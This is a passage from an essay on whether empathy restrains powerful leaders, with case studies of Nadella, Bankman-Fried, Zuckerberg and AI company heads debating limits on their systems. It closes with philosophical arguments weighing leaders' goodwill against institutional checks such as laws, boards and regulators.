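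People often confuse Bloom's argument with Saad's. Bloom thinks empathy makes us favour people like ourselves, whereas Saad thinks it makes Westerners favour outsiders at their own expense. Bloom wants leaders to keep caring about strangers and to count them equally, so he would have to count everyone who dies for want of American medicine. The phrase "suicidal empathy" is also no longer applied only to outsiders. Taylor (2026), in *The strange rise of 'Suicidal Empathy'*, reports that within three months of the publication of Saad's book, the British politician Robert Jenrick was using the phrase to argue for cuts to disability benefits.

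Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson has said that Musk often has more empathy for humanity in general than for the 20 people around him. Hume would find that odd, since he expected sympathy to be strongest for people close by. It makes more sense if Musk's feeling for humanity is closer to the public spirit that Smith saw in Peter the Great, rather than a form of sympathy. An article in the online magazine Public Seminar also uses Smith to answer Musk, arguing that rich people who can't picture themselves in a poor man's place may feel nothing for him. But the article presents Musk as thinking sympathy is a vice, although he had told Rogan that people should care about one another.

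### Satya Nadella and Microsoft's layoffs

Satya Nadella, who became chief executive of Microsoft in 2014, has long said that empathy makes companies better at their work, but he came to it slowly. According to Microsoft, the interviewer at his 1992 job interview asked what he would do if he saw a baby that had fallen in the street. Nadella thought for a couple of minutes and said he would call the emergency number. The interviewer walked him out and told him to pick the baby up and hug it.

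Nadella was 29 when his son Zain was born with severe brain damage. His wife drove the baby from one therapy to another while Nadella brooded about his own ruined plans. He says it took him two years or more to understand that this had happened to Zain, not to him, and that he had to see the world through his son's eyes. This resembles the humility Murdoch described. Nadella told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that empathy is "not a button you switch on" and that life teaches it. WGBH (2017) reported that he also had to work on his own empathy to change Microsoft, whose staff had become resentful and quarrelsome.

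His story is some evidence that an adult can learn perspective-taking. But he tells it himself, in a book about his company, and he learned it through years of daily responsibility for one child, long before he was powerful.

He also argues that empathy is good for business. In Fortune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says Empathy Makes You a Better Innovator* (2017), he attributes Microsoft's most successful products to its understanding of customers' "unmet, unarticulated needs". The Pakistani officials heard a similar argument, that empathy would help their careers. Nadella is describing taking the customer's perspective, which a company can do well without being any kinder to its staff. It can even use what it learns to sell people things they would be better off without.

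Microsoft cut more than 15,000 jobs in 2025, about 7 percent of its workforce, according to *Satya Nadella on the ‘enigma of success’ in the age of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025). In a memo to staff that July, *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, Nadella (2025) wrote that the cuts had been "weighing heavily" on him. He acknowledged that Microsoft was thriving "by every objective measure", that it was investing more than ever, and that its total headcount had hardly changed. He called this "the enigma of success", and said the company needed to keep the humility and empathy it had learned. Since headcount was steady, Microsoft must have been hiring almost as many people as it dismissed, which means it could afford a workforce of that size but wanted different people in it.

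That September an employee asked at a company meeting about a perceived lack of empathy in Microsoft's culture. Nadella replied that "we can do better, and we will do better", according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2025).

The company's later conduct only partly bears him out. In April 2026 Microsoft offered long-serving staff its first voluntary buyout, and more than 30 percent of those eligible took it. In July it cut another 4,800 jobs. In October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 people, with at least eight weeks' pay in the United States, continued health care and continued share vesting, as Herrera (2026) describes in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*. Microsoft expected fewer than 3,000 to accept. Nadella said the offer was meant to ensure everyone "felt like they had agency in making choices". Asked in another interview whether AI-driven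 layoffs might follow, he said he couldn't promise that things would stay the same. Arshad (2026) quotes both remarks in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*.

A worker who can refuse an offer is better off than one who is laid off, so the buyouts may be an improvement on layoffs. But a worker who suspects that layoffs will follow may not feel very free to refuse. Like Microsoft, Google offered buyouts in 2026, and Amazon laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026.

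Nadella's record counts against any claim that an empathetic chief executive will protect his staff's jobs in good times. His empathy may still have been real, since he could have felt bad about the cuts and made them anyway. He has a business degree from the University of Chicago, and may share the belief in a duty to shareholders that Acemoglu and colleagues associate with such degrees. If that belief lay behind the layoffs, more empathy wouldn't have stopped them. Bloom might approve of a chief executive who isn't swayed by the colleagues he can see, if the money did more good elsewhere. Microsoft is spending much of it on data centres for AI, and it is hard to judge whether that does more good.

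### Sam Bankman-Fried and calculation without feeling

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where people bought and stored cryptocurrency, and promised to give away nearly all his fortune. He said he wanted to do as much good as possible for everyone, present and future. But he wrote in a private note to Caroline Ellison, his colleague and sometime girlfriend, that "there's a pretty decent argument that my empathy is fake". Michael Lewis quotes the note in *Going Infinite* (2023).

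FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion was missing. When its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was tried the following autumn, prosecutors showed that he had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, take customers' deposits. Alameda used them to repay its lenders, make investments, buy property and fund political donations. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she had prepared several versions of its accounts on his instructions, so that he could choose which to show a nervous lender. The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

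Ellison also described his ethics to the jury. He had told her that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't fit with trying to produce the greatest good for the most people. He said he would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen had offered him a similar bet, with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried was willing to go on. After ten rounds, the chance that anything is left is

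0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 840,

while the average result, counted in worlds, is

2¹⁰ × 0.0012 ≈ 1.2.

The average keeps rising even though the world almost certainly ends, because one very rare outcome is worth 1,024 worlds. Someone who looks only at the average should play forever. Most people would refuse, and many economists and philosophers think refusing would be right.

Bankman-Fried's case is weak evidence that calculation without sentiment ends in crime, because he may not have meant what he said about ethics. After FTX collapsed, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper in private messages that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had meant only the kind companies use for public relations. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was wrong and regretted only a bad bet on the likelihood of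 getting caught. If his ethics were a front, he was an ordinary fraudster who was unusually articulate. Most philosophers who want to maximize the good also defend honesty, because people who exempt themselves from the rules tend to misjudge the consequences, as he did.

The case also isn't a fair test of Bloom's view, because Bloom wants leaders to be compassionate as well as good at calculating consequences. It comes closer to testing whether someone can do without moral feelings. Most bank managers would be ashamed to steal a depositor's savings, and they don't have to picture her in tears to feel that way. Prinz would say that Bankman-Fried lacked this shame. Smith would add that Bankman-Fried had few people around him who could make him feel it. He lived in the Bahamas with colleagues who owed him their jobs, and FTX had no independent board of the usual sort to question him.

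Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and put customers' losses at $8 billion, with another $3 billion lost by investors and lenders. The bankruptcy administrators later recovered enough to repay most customers more than their accounts had been worth in November 2022, although many missed the large gains that cryptocurrencies had made since. Kaplan had said that a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence. On appeal, Bankman-Fried's lawyers told judges in November 2025 that the jury should have heard more evidence that FTX could have repaid its customers. In January 2026, President Trump said he didn't intend to pardon him.

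### Mark Zuckerberg and the bereaved parents

On 31 January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and controls its parent company, Meta, testified to a US Senate committee about the sexual exploitation of children online. Parents sat behind him with photographs of children who had died after bullying, blackmail or other harm on social media. He said that research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. Senator Josh Hawley then asked whether he would like to apologize to the families. Zuckerberg stood, turned to them and said he was sorry for everything they had "been through". He said nobody should have to suffer as they had, and that this was why Meta invested so much in safety.

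He apologized for their suffering and admitted no part in causing it. An admission might have cost Meta a great deal in court, so we can't infer from his careful words that he felt nothing. The parents certainly gave him more to respond to than a report could have. Senators had just released emails from 2021 in which Nick Clegg, one of Meta's most senior executives, urged him to approve more staff to work on users' safety and wellbeing. Zuckerberg had therefore known of the concerns for years before he had to face anyone affected by them, but he had heard of them from his own executives, as King Xuan heard about his subjects from officials.

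In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram. The accounts are private by default, limit who can message teenagers and what they see, and silence notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta extended Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger in 2025.

These are useful changes, but the apology may have had nothing to do with them. More than 40 states had sued Meta over harm to young people the previous autumn, and Instagram announced the accounts the day before a House committee took up a bill on children's safety online. In September 2025 the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and academic researchers published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that 30 no longer existed or didn't work, and that only eight worked fully as Meta had described. Meta disputed their findings.

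Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that it had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. They awarded her $6 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta. Meta rejected both verdicts. It takes in more than $375 million a day, so the thousands of similar claims still pending threaten it more than either award.

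The hearing gives some support to Hume, because seeing the parents' faces made Zuckerberg say things that emails apparently had not. It also shows the weakness in Mencius's method. King Xuan could spare the ox he had seen, but Zuckerberg could do nothing for these parents' children. He could act only for other children, whom he hadn't met, and he would have to keep doing so long after the parents had gone home. The students watching Elaine mostly helped when they couldn't leave, and Zuckerberg was kept in the hearing for only an afternoon.

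### The heads of AI companies and the limits on their own systems

In November 2026, heads of AI companies argued about who should stay in charge. None of them was talking about empathy, and their dispute is a better test of humility because the question was whether they would accept limits on systems they were proud of.

On 25 November Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both supported keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished an AI that governs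 society from one that completes a task such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Five days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

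perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model has a lower score.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies to improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

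Altman and Brockman in effect admitted that their company might build something it couldn't control. Humility in Whitcomb's sense also requires them to act on this limitation, and so far they have only made an offer that depends on competitors joining in. They could reasonably argue that a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to a less careful one, but that argument also lets every company wait for the others. Altman has changed his mind about outside control before. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, and in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

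Amodei's answer was humbler in one respect, because he named democratic processes as the authority over AI. An agreement among companies would keep humans in charge, but they might be the people who already run the companies. Amodei hasn't given up much either. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, but it does that training itself, without any say from voters. The founders in Broockman's surveys were more willing to share their money than to let outsiders overrule them, and we can't tell from either company's statement whether its leaders are different. That will be easier to judge the first time a limit delays a model that one of them wants to sell.

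### What the five have in common

The leaders in all five cases professed concern for others, and Musk did so in the same conversation in which he attacked empathy. Their professed concern predicted little about how they would treat the people affected by their decisions. It was usually for a very large group, such as civilization, customers or humanity, while the people harmed were smaller groups with little say, such as laid-off programmers or FTX's depositors. It is easier to care about humanity than about depositors, because depositors can demand repayment.

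If the leaders changed their conduct at all, they also tended to do so after pressure from someone outside their control, whether a senator, a prosecutor or a reporter. That pattern may partly reflect which changes get recorded. Outside pressure leaves transcripts and verdicts, while a founder who quietly fixes a product because he felt sorry for one user leaves almost no record.

Nobody seems to have published a study that tests whether empathy can be cultivated in the leaders of technology companies. Nadella came closest. Soon after becoming chief executive, he asked Microsoft's senior leaders to read *Nonviolent Communication*, a book by the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg on listening to others without judging them, and a sports psychologist later worked with them as a group. He had no comparison group, and Microsoft's later success has many other explanations, including its early investment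 in cloud computing. A trial would be more practical in start-up programmes, which train hundreds of new founders a year, than among the leaders of the largest companies. The founders' users and employees, rather than the founders themselves, would have to rate the results.

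## Whether to rely on the goodwill of the powerful at all

Around 55 CE the Stoic philosopher Seneca tried to teach mercy to his pupil Nero, who was about 18 and had been emperor for a year or so. Seneca addressed his book *On Clemency* to Nero and meant it as a mirror in which Nero could enjoy the sight of his own goodness. In the book, Nero reflects that he could wipe out whole tribes or set them free, yet he watches himself "as though I had to give an account of my actions" to the laws.

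In the book, Seneca tells how Burrus, who commanded the imperial guard, had to get Nero's signature to execute two robbers. Nero had often put him off, and when he could delay no longer, he cried out that he wished he had never learned to write. Seneca wanted this impulse to mature into settled judgement rather than pity, which he considered a disorder of weak minds that look at a man's misfortune and ignore its cause. He said the wise ruler dries other people's tears without adding his own, which is close to Bloom's compassion without shared feeling.

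Ancient historians say that Nero poisoned his stepbrother Britannicus in 55, probably some months before Seneca praised Nero's innocence. Nero had his mother killed in 59 and his wife Octavia in 62. In 65 he suspected Seneca of joining a plot against him and ordered him to kill himself.

Seneca's lessons in mercy may have worked for a while. Romans remembered Nero's first years as well governed, though Seneca and Burrus may have done most of the governing. Nero's case alone can't show that rulers never learn mercy. But once the teaching had failed, Romans could remove him only by conspiracy or revolt, and no revolt succeeded until AD 68.

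### Designing for knaves

Hume wrote in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) that people whose only protection is the goodwill of their rulers have "no security at all". He therefore accepted the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave. He thought the maxim "false in fact", since most people aren't knaves, but gave two reasons to follow it. The first is that honour restrains a person acting alone, but someone who acts with a party can count on its approval for whatever helps it, and soon learns to despise its opponents' complaints. The second is that assemblies decide by majority. If self-interest moves five directors on a board of nine, they can outvote the other four, so making those four more compassionate would not change the company's decisions.

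James Madison made the same assumption in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788), a newspaper essay urging Americans to adopt their new constitution. If angels governed, he wrote, nobody would need to control the government. Since they don't, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A senator who wants to matter will resist a president who bypasses the Senate, even if she cares little about anyone's liberty.

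Ambition can check a leader only if some people's ambitions conflict with the leader's. Where a founder holds most of the votes, directors keep their seats by pleasing him, so their ambition adds to his power. Checks on such a company have to come mainly from outside, from regulators, courts, unions and competitors.

Even Hume left some room for goodwill. The House of Commons of his day controlled public money and could have taken over the whole government. He thought it held back because many members wanted jobs from the Crown, an influence that the Crown's opponents called corruption. But he also thought the Crown could carry a vote only with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

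### A kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, objects to relying on goodwill even when the powerful are not knaves. He revives the Roman view that a slave whose gentle master lets him do as he likes is still a slave. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he describes domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices at will, for example by removing an option, lying about it or threatening you. An employer with the power to fire people for speaking out about politics might still let them speak, but they would be speaking by his permission, which he could withdraw.

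Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about another person's power over you. One is the chance that he will use it, which falls as he becomes kinder. The other is that he has it at all, which remains true however unlikely he is to use it. Suppose a course for chief executives reduced an employee's chance of unfair dismissal from one in ten to zero. The first worry would disappear, but the second would be as strong as before.

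Nobody can be sure how a person will feel in ten years, and a kind founder can sell his company or die, leaving a successor with the power but not the kindness. This is a reason to limit power, even though many people would prefer a kind boss with unlimited power to a harsh one bound by rules. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit recalls that the British Parliament lifted the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists hated, but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists went on complaining.

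Pettit thinks people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. At work, he would protect that security through unions and laws against dismissal without cause. He grants that social norms and fear of disgrace are sometimes enough to restrain the rich. So the company of people who speak frankly, which Smith recommended to the prosperous, could count as a protection, but the impartial spectator a rich man imagines judging his conduct could not, because he can ignore it.

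Thomas Simpson of Oxford replies in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can be free by Pettit's standard. He imagines a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, drawing water from a well that upper-caste villagers share. The villagers have come to reject caste, and he no longer thinks about danger. But only their new convictions stop them from joining forces to attack him, so he is still unfree by that standard, as is anyone who lives among other people. Simpson concludes that freedom always rests partly on other people's virtue. Pettit answers that a group that might form one day is not yet a master. That is a reasonable reply about the village, but neither argument helps a founder who already controls his company, since he doesn't need anyone to join him.

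### What pity did in Paris

The political thinker Hannah Arendt worried about rulers who feel a great deal. In *On Revolution* (1963), she distinguished compassion, being struck by one person's suffering as if it were contagious, from pity, a feeling about the suffering of a multitude. Her "compassion" is closer to what psychologists call affective empathy. In her account, we feel compassion only for someone in front of us, while pity has no such limit and people can enjoy it for its own sake.

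Arendt's main example is the French Revolution. Robespierre and his allies claimed to act for the poor, whose misery seemed boundless, so they saw no reason to limit what they did to end it. She quotes a petition from a district of Paris that begged the deputies to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity. She concluded that pity, as a source of virtue, has "a greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself". Courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during the Terror of 1793 and 1794.

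Foreign invasion, civil war and the deputies' fear of one another also explain much of the killing, and politicians' speeches are weak evidence of what they felt. Still, Arendt identifies a danger that better training in concern would not remove. A founder who pities the millions he expects his product to save can dismiss the nurse who says it nearly killed her. Arendt preferred solidarity, a reasoned commitment to interests that the strong and the weak share.

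She thought the American Revolution escaped this danger because its leaders weren't preoccupied with mass poverty, but she acknowledged that they had overlooked the misery of the slaves. Madison, who owned slaves, designed checks that protected citizens from their government but left about 700,000 enslaved people at the mercy of their masters. Institutions protect the people their designers consider, and sympathy for those left out may be what leads designers to include them.

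### Sad stories and the strong

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought we nearly always have to rely on the goodwill of the powerful. In *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, a lecture he gave for Amnesty in Oxford in 1993, he began with Serbian guards who tortured Muslim prisoners in Bosnia. The guards did not think they were violating human rights, because they did not think of Muslims as fully human, so a proof that all human beings have rights would not have moved them. As Patrícia Fernandes explains in *Richard Rorty On Rights*, Rorty wanted people to stop looking for such proofs and focus on "sentimental education".

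Richard Rorty thought that philosophy had done less for moral progress than stories that lead the listener to see a stranger as someone like himself, by describing what it is like to be far from home, for example, or how the stranger's mother would grieve for her. One such story, Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel about slavery, *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. Rorty thought these stories work only on people who feel safe enough to listen. Rousseau thought that safety made the nobility pitiless, so the two would disagree about whether such stories are likely to move a billionaire.

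Rorty knew the complaint that his method leaves the weak waiting for the strong to become nice. He agreed that this is a revolting thought and that we would rather see progress come from below. But he thought we resist the idea out of resentment. We hate having to wait for the strong to turn their "piggy little eyes" to the suffering of the weak, so we hope for something that will hurt them if they don't, whether God, a workers' uprising or the authority of reason. He thought this hope gives us no reason to believe that such a thing exists.

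Rorty's emphasis on sentiment is a good answer to philosophers who expected reason alone to restrain the powerful, but a weaker one to Hume and Madison, who set one group's interests against another's and didn't depend on anyone becoming more sympathetic. Stories also didn't end American slavery by themselves. It took a war, in which about 180,000 black soldiers fought for the Union. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said in 1857 that "power concedes nothing without a demand". *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security*, a reassessment of Rorty's lecture, recommends keeping his emphasis on sentiment but adding an analysis of who is responsible when people's rights go unfulfilled.

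### The people behind the rules

People write, fund and obey the rules, so their motives matter even when the rules are well designed. Congress had already voted money for USAID when Musk boasted of destroying the agency, but the vote didn't save its programmes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff may have acted from loyalty or to protect the value of their shares, but either way the board's power depended on their accepting it.

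Rules also leave officials some discretion. The American parole officers who did a half-hour empathy exercise worked under the same laws as their colleagues, but fewer of the people they supervised went back into custody.

Madison thought his checks also depended on virtue. At Virginia's convention on the constitution in June 1788, he said that no form of government could make people secure if they had no virtue at all. He relied on voters to have enough of it to choose decent representatives. A system of checks needs a modest amount of decency in many people, which is much less to expect of human character than the great decency Seneca needed from Nero.

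### Pope Leo's request

Pope Leo XIV has urged both approaches on the people who build AI. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good rather than for profit, as the Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). On 30 October 2026 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that we already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI, and that we now need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

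Pettit could have written that list, but it came from the head of a church that has spent two thousand years trying to improve people's hearts. The list did not include a plan for creating such institutions. We can also agree more easily that we know the principles when they are general. In November the heads of the AI companies all favoured human control, but OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how to measure the systems they wanted to limit.

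The Pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control, because a person whom a system puts on a target list may become just a data point. This is partly an argument for keeping sentiment inside institutions. Nero's reluctance to sign delayed two executions, but software that draws up a list feels no reluctance, and an official who approves the list in bulk may feel little.

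### Excuses and fines

Goodwill can become an excuse for avoiding rules. Technology founders have been more willing to pay higher taxes than to accept regulation, and a company that sends its leaders on an empathy course could cite that as a reason not to regulate it. In 2019 Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz reported that when companies took modest voluntary steps to protect the environment, support for stricter laws fell among activists and officials as well as the public. Empathy training might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

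The two approaches also compete for attention. A half-hour exercise takes almost no time away from other work, but legislators have few hours to spend on any one company. An apology to bereaved parents is more compelling on television than a clause about default settings, and the executive who apologizes gets some of the credit.

Rules can drive out goodwill. The economist Bruno Frey warned in 1997 that a constitution for knaves would crowd out civic virtue. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect in 2000 at ten nurseries in Haifa, where parents often collected their children late. Six of the nurseries introduced a small fine, and late collections there roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and then came to see lateness as something they could buy. Meta could come to see New Mexico's penalty,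 which was less than a day's revenue, as a price in the same way. A court order to change the product would be harder to treat as one.

Law and goodwill can help each other in a case like that of Nora, the founder whose software writes hospital rotas. A law could require companies like hers to answer safety complaints from hospital staff within a month. The nurse would then have a right to a reply, whatever Nora felt about her, but Nora's humility would still affect whether it came from a lawyer or from somebody who had looked at the rota.

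A rule can even create goodwill, as happened among rich pupils when Delhi's private schools were ordered to admit poor children. Pettit told Mounk that "law and culture support one another".

The effect is less certain in boardrooms. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a German law that gave workers a third of the seats on some companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. They compared companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that exempted new ones. Companies with workers on the board invested more but did not pay higher wages. The workers' representatives watched the managers and couldn't be dismissed by them, but they held only a third of the votes.
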